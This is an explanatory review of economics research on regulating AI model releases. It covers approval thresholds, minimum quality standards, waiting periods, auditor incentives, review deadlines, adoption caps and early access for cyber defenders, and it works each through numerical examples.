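*Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022, refereed) studies how a regulator should respond when the applicant can stop testing. Suppose a developer will earn 100 if the regulator approves its model, and another month of testing costs 10. After some bad results, the developer sees only an 8% chance of passing, so it would quit even if the regulator thought another month was worthwhile. If the regulator lowers the approval standard enough to raise that chance to 12%, the developer continues.

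McClellan shows that the best approval threshold depends on the history of the tests and falls as testing goes on. If the applicant has private information, the regulator may also offer a fast track, with a threshold that starts low and jumps when the fast track expires. Applicants that expect good results soon would probably gain most from this option.

A large AI developer could easily afford the tests, but the delay might still lead it to give up on approval and move on to its next model. If a regulator lowered the approval standard for a developer that threatened to quit, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the regulator had simply given in to industry pressure.

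### Minimum standards

A regulator could forbid release until a model reaches a minimum quality. Qi finds that the right minimum produces the socially best outcome even when two developers are racing. In Qi's example, the socially best release time for both is 2.64, when quality is 0.93. If the regulator requires that quality, neither developer can release earlier to get ahead and neither gains by waiting longer, so both release at 2.64.

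Qi also claims that any lower standard is better than none if it exceeds the quality the developers would have chosen themselves. This doesn't hold once the error about simultaneous release is corrected. Without a standard, one developer releases at 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40. A standard of 0.5 prevents any release before 0.69. At that point, each developer would get 0.23 from releasing immediately and taking half the market, but 0.215 from waiting and taking 30%, so both release immediately. The standard improves the first model but makes the second one much worse.

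| Minimum quality | Release dates | Total for society |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 and 2.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Both at 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | Both at 1.20 | 0.46 |
| 0.93 | Both at 2.64 | 0.71 |

These figures use Qi's assumption that developers releasing at the same moment split the market equally. If one of them always counted as first, the other would wait until 2.40 in every row but the last, and a higher standard would always help. The example shows that a low standard can encourage developers to release on the first permitted day, but it is too simple to show where a real standard would start to backfire.

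A real standard also needs a measurable definition of quality. Qi notes that work on technical standards for the EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, and argues that a standard nobody can define precisely may just delay releases. If the regulator publishes the test, developers can train their models to pass it without making them much safer. A standard in one country leaves developers free to release earlier in another.

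### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer announces that its model is finished and may release it after a fixed time Δ. Qi claims that this always makes matters worse. In Qi's draft, the developer must stop improving the model when it announces, just as a drug company can't change a drug's formula while regulators review it. Qi argues that developers would announce Δ earlier to keep their place in the race, so they would release worse models on the same date as they would without the waiting period. If Δ were 0.19, the quality of the first release would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

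Qi's own formulas contradict this. A developer that freezes its model at time a, and is first to do so, earns

0.7 × e^(−0.1(a + Δ)) × (1 − e^(−a))

which is its payoff without the waiting period multiplied by e^(−0.1Δ). The wait multiplies the second developer's payoff by the same factor. It therefore doesn't change whether a developer would rather lead or follow, and the first developer still freezes its model at 0.38. With a Δ of 0.19, it releases that model at 0.57. In the appendix, Qi cancels the factor and arrives at the original condition for freezing the model, but then still states that developers freeze it earlier by Δ.

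In this example, the waiting period delays both releases by 0.19 without changing the models' quality. This delay reduces the discounted total for society by about 2%.

Qi's formula for the announcement date would be right if developers could keep improving their models during the wait. They would announce earlier by Δ and still release at 0.38 with the same quality. Qi says the wait would then lead to later and better releases, but by the draft's formulas this happens only if the wait is longer than 0.38, because a developer can't announce before it has begun work.

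The claim that developers freeze worse models would hold if sales instead ended on a fixed date. Suppose a developer in a country without the rule will release a much better model at time 5, which ends sales of both existing ones. For simplicity, suppose also that developers don't discount future income. Without a waiting period, the first developer freezes its model at time 0.28 and the second at time 1.50. With a waiting period of 1, they freeze them at 0.25 and 1.31. The wait leaves less time for sales, so each developer stops work sooner to recover some of it. The first model's quality falls from 0.25 to 0.22 and the second's from 0.78 to 0.73.

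Qi is then right about the direction of the effect, but it is much smaller than in the draft, where a wait of 1 would make both developers freeze their models at the start. The assumption is also fairly realistic, since a national rule may not change when foreign rivals and open-weight models arrive. A wait that binds every leading developer would therefore do less damage than one that binds only some of them.

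A waiting period can still help if developers use it for testing. In Choi and colleagues' race to the bottom, for example, a rule that made both developers wait would leave them and society better off. But if every correction restarts the wait, a developer that finds a fault during it has a reason not to fix it. Qi correctly notes a related problem: a developer that must freeze its model early can't respond to what it learns afterwards.

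### The testers' own incentives

All of these rules depend on somebody testing the models well. Under one proposal, governments would set safety targets and license private regulators to check that AI companies meet them, and every company would have to hire one of these regulators. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023, preprint) uses a mathematical model to study how governments should pay the regulators.

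In the model, companies race to develop a new AI capability, and a company that skips safety precautions works faster. A regulator can either invest in good tools, which let it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or save the money and catch nobody. It slows down any company it catches. Companies see how much the regulator has invested before they decide how careful to be.

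The government could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. Bova and colleagues call the second method "vigilant incentives". The table shows what a regulator earns if good tools cost 1 and the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
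|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The middle row matters most because there the regulator's choice decides whether companies are safe. If a regulator paid by bounty invests in good tools, companies behave safely for fear of being caught, so it collects no bounties and loses the money it invested. It does better not to invest, and companies then become unsafe. Under the vigilant method, the regulator earns more with good tools because it keeps its payment when nothing goes wrong.

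The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of good tools, but Bova and colleagues warn against making it too large. Generous payments encourage regulators to invest in the tools even when the risks are low, and companies then slow down when society would prefer them to go faster. Companies can also slow down too much if regulators become too good at catching unsafe ones. In the simulations, a detection rate of around 0.6 brings companies' behaviour closest to what society wants.

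The government can also take back the payment only if it finds out that a regulator missed something. It could probably detect frequent failures such as fraud or leaked data, but it would learn of a rare disaster only after it happened, so a careless regulator could be paid for years. Companies would also choose their own regulators and might prefer lenient ones. Bova and colleagues mention the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis as a case in which risks went relatively unnoticed.

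### Deadlines for the regulator

Developers will want regulators to decide quickly. The United States has tried to ensure this for drugs. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on applications by set deadlines, which were initially six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, used data on new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005 to examine the effects. They found that approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times:

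| Later problem | Odds, compared with drugs approved at other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given the FDA's most serious warning label | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one form of the drug discontinued by its maker | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs run into such problems, so the true effect could be small or very large. The FDA also didn't assign approval dates at random. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with doubtful evidence, and those drugs would be more likely to cause problems whatever the deadline.

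FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant link when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that deadlines change when regulators decide, and weaker evidence that deadlines make those decisions worse.

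A deadline for AI reviews could be riskier or safer than this, depending on what happens when time runs out. If approval is automatic, a developer gains by submitting a complicated application late in the year, when the reviewers are busy. If the regulator can extend the review by publicly explaining why, it has less reason to rush. The regulator could also approve a larger test at the deadline, which avoids an all-or-nothing decision.

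### Which laws can stop a release

Some laws on advanced AI let officials delay a release, while others only require developers to publish or submit documents. China has the clearest requirement for permission. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, they can't launch a service to the public until the authorities accept the filing. Qi calls this the only working system of mandatory approval before release. But the assessment is mostly about whether a model produces forbidden content, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

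The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is about 11 days' revenue, which could easily be more than it gained by releasing a few weeks early.

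The Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, though they usually do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

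California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires documents. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and the largest developers must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. No state official decides whether the risk is acceptable. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2026 rate. The developer may also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

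New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and is closer to California's law, which also followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that the governor vetoed in 2024.

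| Law | What the developer must do | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Pass a security assessment and file before offering a service to the public | Yes, before release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Not through an approval requirement, but the Commission can seek restrictions or withdrawal |
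| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Show that the system meets the requirements, usually by self-assessment | Yes, if the system doesn't meet them |
| California's SB 53 | Publish reports and, for the largest developers, a safety framework | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish safety plans and report incidents | No |

A law that only requires documents may delay a release slightly, because the developer must finish its assessment before publishing a summary. The documents can also give courts evidence of what the developer knew. But under California's law, a developer that finds a serious risk and accurately discloses it may still release the model.

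A government may also have powers outside these laws. The United States, for example, had no approval system for AI models when it issued the order against Claude Fable 5. But developers can't plan for such an order as they could for a published standard, so it gives them a weaker incentive to do extra testing beforehand.

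## Caps on how fast a model may spread

Under approval rules, a regulator decides on a release once or twice. But the number of people using a hosted model usually grows over weeks or months, and a regulator could limit that growth while it watches for harm. However, the developer sees most of the evidence first, and the regulator may not know what the developer has learned or how quickly it learns. In the working paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that best protects society when the regulator is this badly informed.

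### A limit with freedom below it

In their analysis, a technology has a level, such as the number of people using it, which can rise but not fall. A higher level is better if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. The regulator first announces a tax, a subsidy or a hard limit for each level, and can make these depend on evidence it sees later. The developer then raises the level step by step, learning as it goes and deciding at each step whether to continue. It knows everything the regulator knows and possibly much more. Given the same evidence, it would raise the level further than the regulator would like, because it escapes some of the harm, gains more than others from success, or is racing a rival.

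For each rule, the regulator considers the way the developer could learn that would be worst for society. It then picks the rule with the best worst case, without trying to guess how the developer learns. Economists call such a rule robust.

The best rule by this standard is a hard limit with no tax on growth below it. The limit rises or falls as the regulator's own evidence changes.

Suppose that up to 100 million people might use a model. If it is safe, society gains $1 per user. If it is harmful, the damage in millions of dollars is l²/20, where l is the number of users in millions. That is $20 million at 20 million users and $500 million at 100 million. If the chance of harm is p, society's expected gain is

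(1 − p)l − pl²/20

which is highest when l = 10(1 − p)/p. A regulator that puts the chance of harm at 20% would therefore set the limit at 40 million users, where society expects to gain $16 million. The developer receives the whole benefit but bears only half of the damage. With no limit and nothing more to learn, it would stop at 80 million users, where society's expected gain is zero.

### Why no learning is the worst case

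Now suppose the developer privately gets new evidence about the risk once 10 million people are using the model. The evidence has a one-in-four chance of raising its estimate of the risk to 50%, and otherwise lowers the estimate to 10%. After bad news, the developer stops at 20 million users, where society expects to break even. If it had gone on to 40 million, society would have expected to lose $20 million. After good news, it grows to the limit, where society expects to gain $28 million. Averaged over both cases, society expects to gain $21 million, compared with $16 million if the developer learned nothing.

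Under this rule, learning can't make the result worse than $16 million. If the news doesn't change the developer's behaviour, the developer still grows to 40 million users and the average stays at $16 million. If the news makes the developer stop early, society gains too, because both lose the same benefit but society avoids twice as much damage as the developer does. If the developer learns nothing, no rule can beat $16 million, because the regulator would also have chosen 40 million users.

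Without a cap on growth, learning about a model's risk can leave society worse off. Suppose a harmful model could be detected at any point as use grows from 80 to 100 million people, but usually isn't. Each extra million users without trouble makes the developer slightly more confident that the model is safe. By 100 million, its estimate of the risk has fallen only from 20% to 17%, just enough to keep it expanding all the way. The developer catches only one harmful model in five, and society's expected loss is $16 million, compared with zero if the developer had learned nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this pattern weak optimism and conclude that "a little learning is dangerous". They think it arises naturally when the harm is a rare disaster, since each month without one is mildly reassuring.

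This weakens the argument that developers can manage the risk because they learn as they release, but it doesn't show that learning usually makes things worse. The table compares the limit against having no rule and against a tax of $0.40 per user, which would also make a developer that learned nothing stop at 40 million. Weak optimism means reassurance just strong enough to keep the developer growing under each rule. The figures are society's expected gain in millions of dollars, excluding tax revenue.

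| Rule | No learning | News at 10 million users | Weak optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | −16 |
| Tax of $0.40 per user | 16 | 31 | 13 |
| Limit of 40 million users | 16 | 21 | 16 |

The limit gives the best guarantee, but it does much worse than the other two in the middle column because it holds back a model that the developer has good reason to think is safe. The tax guarantees almost as much and gains more from good news, so a regulator that thought weak optimism unlikely could reasonably prefer it in this example. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that they don't think robustness is always, or even often, a good guide to policy. They defend it here because a small difference in caution between the developer and society can otherwise grow into very large losses. If the damage grew without a ceiling, for instance, society's losses could be unlimited.

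The plain limit does at least as well as any other robust rule that doesn't switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding growth. For example, suppose the regulator kept the 40 million limit and also paid the developer $0.50 per user. Society would still be sure of an expected $16 million, but after the bad news at 10 million users, the payment would lead the developer to continue to 40 million instead of stopping at 20 million. The average would then fall from $21 million to $16 million.

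### Limiting growth over time

A limit on the level of adoption does not depend on the date. In a second working paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people can learn both by scaling up and by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption relies only on learning by waiting, and Gans's main case relies only on learning by use. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other, since some side effects may appear only after many people have used a model for a long time.

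In each period, the developer chooses a level of use no lower than the last one. The regulator caps that level and revises later caps as evidence arrives. It sets the caps by working out what it would do if it controlled the model itself and had only its own evidence.

The same model is now used over two periods that count equally. At the end of the first, public evidence exposes a harmful model 60% of the time and never makes a safe one look harmful. Nobody can reduce the number of users, so any harm from first-period users continues in the second period even if the evidence shows the model is harmful. A regulator choosing the number of users would start with 25 million, where one more user adds $0.80 of expected benefit and $0.80 of expected harm over the two periods. The developer would start with 50 million because it counts only half of the harm, so a cap of 25 million would constrain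 it.

The evidence has a 12% chance of being bad, in which case the regulator allows no further growth. Otherwise the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 9%, and the cap rises to 100 million.

| Rule | Users in the first period | Users after bad evidence | Users otherwise | Society's expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 million | 50 million | 100 million | $40 million |
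| Permanent cap of 40 million | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million | $32 million |
| Cap that responds to evidence | 25 million | 25 million | 100 million | $50 million |

A permanent cap is worse here than no cap, because it blocks growth even after the evidence has become reassuring.

The regulator should set a higher first cap if evidence of harm comes only from people using the model. If a harmful model could be identified only once 40 million people were using it, a cap of 25 million would produce no evidence. The best first cap would be 40 million, and society's expected gain would be $46.4 million.

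Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in their first theorem that caps chosen this way give the best possible guarantee, whatever else the developer learns and however much less cautious it is. In the first part of the proof, they consider the possibility that the developer knows nothing beyond the regulator's evidence. No rule can then do better than the regulator choosing each step itself, so no rule can guarantee more than $50 million in the example.

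The second part shows that the caps never deliver less. A developer that always grows to the cap carries out the regulator's own plan. One that stays below the cap gives up some benefit now so that it can still stop if bad news comes later. Relative to the benefit, society values that option at least as much as the developer does, because society suffers more if the model is harmful. The main difficulty is showing that this remains true when the developer takes account of everything it might learn in future, which Koh and Sanguanmoo do by reasoning backwards from the last period.

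They also consider a harmful technology that can become safe over time as people develop protections, and assume that making it safe is harder once use is widespread. Waiting then has a second benefit, but the same kind of cap is still the best robust rule.

### Why the regulator would keep to the caps

A rule is less useful if everyone expects the regulator to abandon it. The second theorem shows that, when there are finitely many possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that is time-consistent, not counting rules that differ from it only in payments that affect nobody's choices. Time-consistent here means that, whatever has happened so far, no new rule would be at least as good for society under every way the developer might learn, and better under some.

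Rules can fail this test for several reasons. A developer may stop growing to win a more lenient rule, just as a customer may put off buying because he expects the shop to cut its price. The regulator may have learned enough to rule out the case that justified the rule, or it may no longer want to enforce the rule at the level the technology has reached.

The proof first shows that every robust rule must forbid growth beyond the same caps and must not make reaching a cap more expensive for the developer than staying below it. Robust rules can therefore differ in their effects only by rewarding growth, as the payment of $0.50 per user did. But once the developer is below the cap, the regulator would rather cancel the reward, so that bad news can persuade the developer to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this change "ironing" and apply it backwards from the last period and the highest level until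 only the plain caps remain.

The plain caps also remove a developer's reason to stop just to get better terms. If a developer less cautious than the regulator stops below the cap, the regulator can infer that it too would want to stop, and so has no reason to offer better terms.

In the example, the rule freezes growth after bad evidence and allows 100 million users otherwise, which is also what the regulator wants once the evidence arrives. If the regulator had promised 100 million users regardless of the evidence, it would want to break that promise after bad news. The result rules out only changes the regulator would make to improve social welfare, so lobbying or a change of government could still undo the rule.

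### More than one developer

Both papers consider a single developer. If three developers each had 25 million users, and the harm depended on the total, a harmful design shared by all three would do nine times as much damage as one developer's model alone. A regulator would have to cap the total number of users and divide it among the developers. If it allocated users first come, first served, developers would race to fill the quota. Fixed shares would avoid this, and might also weaken the motive to release first, because a leader couldn't take most of the market before its rivals arrived.

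If the cap rises with time since launch, a developer could release an unfinished model early just to make the cap start rising sooner, then replace it with a better model once the cap is high. The regulator could prevent this by raising the cap only in response to evidence about the current model, but it would then have to decide when an update counts as a new model.

Foreign rivals limit how long any cap can last. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* analyses a regulator that promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. In its scenario, safety research must make the final model 57 times less dangerous to meet the ceiling. That takes at least 17 months even if all computing power goes to it, and development may last no more than 30 months. The regulator can therefore keep both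 promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the paper assumes, and nobody has measured that productivity. An adaptive speed limit avoids the conflict because it sets no deadline, but a government worried about a rival may not accept that.

### Measuring scale and harm

The number of users is easy to state but often a poor measure of how widely a model has spread. One business customer may put the model in front of millions of people, and one programmer may run hundreds of agents. A regulator could instead measure how much text the model processes or how much computing power is used to run it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor large-scale computing and distinguish training from everyday use. None of these measures works for an open-weight model. Publishing the weights raises the model's possible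 use to its maximum at once, so the regulator can only allow or forbid publication.

The usefulness of speed limits also depends on harm growing with the number of users. That is plausible for lost jobs or damage to schools, but less so for a serious attack that one person could carry out. If one user in a million would attempt such an attack, a cap of 1 million users would still leave a 63% chance of admitting at least one attacker. Controlling who gets access would be more useful against such attacks than limiting the number of users.

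*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of creating a stronger one. A cap on users can't prevent the second danger, which may arise before release. By slowing a model's spread, a cap also adds months in which the partly released model can do harm.

Both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's papers assume that use can't fall, but a developer can often withdraw a hosted model. If the developer in the two-period example could withdraw its model after bad evidence, the best first cap would be 40 million users instead of 25 million, and society's expected gain would rise from $50 million to $56 million.

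### When the regulator is wrong

The guarantee protects society against what the regulator doesn't know about the developer, but not against the regulator's mistakes about the technology. Suppose the regulator thinks the risk is 20% and so sets the single limit at 40 million users. If the risk is really 40%, society expects to lose $8 million, whereas a limit of 15 million users would have brought an expected gain of $4.5 million. If the risk is really 10%, society expects to gain $28 million, instead of $40.5 million with a limit of 90 million users.

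Like Guerreiro and colleagues' limit on test users, this limit still works well when the developer is too optimistic. Even if the developer ignores bad news and grows to 40 million users whatever happens, the regulator still expects society to gain $16 million.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't claim that governments should impose a speed limit now. In hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling has taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

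### Usage caps, rate limits and phased rollouts

Developers already restrict use in ways that resemble these rules, but often for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. The main methods restrict different things:

| Method | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on users | The number of people with access | How much each person uses the model |
| Rate limit | How much one account can use the model in an hour or a day | The number of accounts |
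| Cap on total use | All the text processed, or the computing power that serves the model | The harm done by each use |
| Phased rollout | The share of customers with access at each stage | Everything, once the last stage begins |

A rate limit makes it harder for one person to automate thousands of attacks, unless they can open thousands of accounts. It does little to reduce harms that come from many people each using the model moderately. When harm depends on total use, a cap on total use matches the theory most closely, but the regulator needs reliable data from the developer.

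A phased rollout works like an adaptive speed limit only if bad evidence can stop it. Suppose a developer plans to expand from 25 million users to 100 million, and evidence after the first stage raises the estimated risk to one in three. If the developer bears half of the harm, it will still expand to 40 million users, although stopping at 25 million would be best for society. A rollout that the developer controls therefore helps most when the evidence is so bad that even the developer would stop.

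*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on the economic risks of rapid AI adoption, proposes that regulators require slower rollouts in sectors where sudden job losses could destabilise the economy, such as financial and legal services, and allow faster use elsewhere. This could help when harms differ between sectors, but a developer selling a general-purpose model may not know which sector a customer is in.

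Evidence from existing programmes is thin. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes, of which there were about 100 by 2023, and note that the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required member states to set up AI sandboxes by August 2026. But the theory relies on a strict limit, while real sandboxes usually combine looser rules with advice from the regulator. Allen (2025) reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* that there is little empirical evidence on whether this combination is good policy. The existing evidence suggests that sandboxes benefit participating technology firms, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting innovations benefit anyone else.

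## Early access for defenders before wide release

A cap on the number of users does little against an attack that one person could carry out, but a developer can also choose who gets a model first. The order matters most for models that are good at finding software flaws, because a company can use such a model to find and repair flaws in its own programs, while a criminal can use it to break into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools that detect software flaws may help attackers as well as defenders.

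Early access is useful only where defenders can turn it into protection. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines, but nobody can fix human bodies that way. The report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Research on early access therefore focuses on computer security.

### When to disclose a software flaw

Security researchers have long faced a similar choice when they find a flaw in a program. They can publish it immediately, which warns users but also informs attackers, or report it privately to the program's maker and wait. In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu analysed a case in which a coordinator sets a deadline for publication and the maker decides when to release a repair. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, summarise the finding that the best deadline is long enough for the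 maker to finish the repair but short enough to make it hurry.

Suppose a secret flaw causes users 2 units of harm a week, because some attackers find it on their own, and a published flaw causes 20 units a week until the maker repairs it. The maker needs at least eight weeks to repair it, but would take 30 if nobody pressed it. Total harm is 160 units with immediate publication, 60 with permanent secrecy, and 16 with a publication deadline of eight weeks. With a four-week deadline it is 88, because the flaw is public for four weeks before the repair is ready.

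The industry settled on a deadline of 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. But keeping a flaw secret until the deadline works only if attackers are unlikely to find it themselves in the meantime, and AI makes finding flaws easier. If a secret flaw cost users 15 a week instead of 2, they would lose 120 over the eight-week deadline, only 40 less than if the flaw were published immediately. Attackers can also compare the repaired program with the old one to work out what the flaw was. Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this now takes hours instead of days or weeks.

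Early access applies the idea of coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI models. In coordinated disclosure, a coordinator gives defenders early notice of a flaw. Here, the AI developer takes the coordinator's place and gives defenders a better model than attackers have.

### How long the head start should last

In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, the developer first commits to a window of some weeks during which only defenders have the new model and attackers keep using the previous one. The two sides then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender must find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, after which users take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can then attack every week until everyone has installed the repair, and can also derive an exploit from a repair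 the defender has shipped.

Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better model raises that chance. For example, an attacker that has found a flaw has a 26% chance each week of producing a working exploit with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 14% with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average time each side would take at the paper's rates, for a single flaw and without copying.

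| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a repair after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Landolt and colleagues argue that when both sides have the same model, the attacker finishes first because its path is shorter. At their own rates, this is true of the newer models but not of GPT-4o, with which the defender finishes first. More broadly, they argue that better models don't help defenders much if attackers get them too. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' total loss falls only from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is a week's damage from an unrepaired flaw.

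With two flaws, the best early-access window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. It reduces the defenders' loss by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27. The developer loses 0.05 for each week of waiting, or 1.2 in all, so the net gain is 2.28. With one flaw, the best window is about 12 weeks. Withholding the model from everybody does not help, because it leaves defenders and attackers equally equipped.

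These lengths depend on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues couldn't estimate from public data. They tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best window was neither zero nor unlimited. Five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated the weekly rates from benchmark results. When Landolt and colleagues varied the rates at random within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, some window was best in 80% to 95% of cases. The finding that a window helps is therefore more reliable than the figure of 168 days, though it still depends on the assumption that attackers stay one generation behind.

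The analysis also assumes an unusually well-motivated developer, one that counts the defenders' losses in full. A developer that counted less than about a third of the defenders' gain would do better to release at once than to wait 24 weeks, although it might still choose a shorter window. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's window may be shorter than is best for society and leave the remedy to later work.

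### Giving defenders a reason to use the time

Defenders in that analysis always work on repairs, but a real company may not bother if the harm falls on its customers. In the working paper *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) studies how to combine early access with liability. He considers a bank that searches its software for flaws while an attacker, who needs to find only one, does the same. Liability here falls on the bank, not the AI developer, and is the share of a breach's cost that the bank must bear. It gives the bank a reason to use the extra time from early access to make repairs.

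Gans finds that full liability, which makes the bank take account of all the harm, can lead to extra spending on defence that exceeds the harm it prevents. This can happen because an attacker that expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has a reason to hurry.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a breach would cost 100, and the bank can spend 10 or 20 on defence. If the attacker works at a steady pace, the chance of a breach is 40% when the bank spends 10 and 25% when it spends 20. If the attacker hurries, the chances rise to 50% and 35%. The attacker hurries only if it expects the bank to spend 20.

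With full liability, the bank is better off spending 20 whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows this and hurries, so defence spending and expected harm total 55. With half liability, the bank spends 10, and the attacker keeps a steady pace because it believes the bank will spend only that much, so the total is 50. The bank with full liability would gain if it could convince the attacker that it would spend only 10, but it can't, because it would then want to spend 20.

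A long window changes this, because the attacker can't hurry until it has the model. Suppose a long window reduces the chance of a breach to 30% if the bank spends 10 and 15% if it spends 20. The total cost is then 35 under full liability and 40 under half liability. Gans finds that a longer window never calls for lower liability, and that full liability is best if the window is long enough.

But everyone else has to wait longer for the model. Suppose a short window with half liability brings the bank's spending and expected harm to 43. The table adds the public's cost from the delay, which is 1, 5 or 10 for the short window and 5, 20 or 40 for the long one.

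| Policy | Total if delay costs little | Total if delay costs more | Total if delay costs a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release, half liability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Short window, half liability | 44 | 48 | 53 |
| Long window, full liability | 40 | 55 | 75 |

In this example, the best window is shorter and the best liability is weaker when the public gains more from having the model, which agrees with Gans's result. By the same reasoning, withholding the model altogether should be best when the harm remaining after a window exceeds the value of wider access.

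Gans also finds that when search tools improve equally for attackers and defenders, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the best window doesn't necessarily get longer. In Landolt and colleagues' analysis, a bigger jump from one model to the next does lengthen the best window, because defenders gain more of an advantage during the window. Gans's policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not hold for a hospital running old software full of known flaws.

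### Attackers who don't need the model

An early-access window gives defenders no head start over attackers who already have an equally good model. Attackers might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary, or use a similar one from another company or country. The analysis in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* depends on how quickly each group can find such a substitute. Like Landolt and colleagues, it builds on Arora, Telang and Xu, but it compares how long attackers take to find a substitute with how long defenders take to put protection in place.

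In the baseline scenario, well-resourced attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute for the restricted model, and ordinary defenders need nearly a year and a half. After a year of restriction, about 61% of those attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders, so the restriction would be holding back a larger share of defenders than of well-resourced attackers. But amateur attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so wide release could help them most.

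A head start is real only if a defender has its protection running before attackers find a substitute and before the window ends. The chance of that is

d/(d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s)τ))

where τ is the length of the window in years, d is 1 divided by the defender's average time to deploy protection, and s is 1 divided by the attackers' average time to find a substitute. The paper's baseline for d is 2.5, an average of about 21 weeks. The table shows the chance of a real head start at that speed.

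| Length of window | Attackers need a year on average | Six months | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 32% | 30% | 26% |
| 24 weeks | 57% | 49% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 71% | 56% | 38% |

If attackers need six months to find a substitute for the model, extending defenders' early access from 24 weeks to forever raises the chance that a repair is deployed in time only from 49% to 56%. Keeping the window at 24 weeks and doubling the speed of deployment raises it from 49% to 69%. Money spent on faster repairs may therefore do more good than a longer delay, unless attackers are slow to find substitutes.

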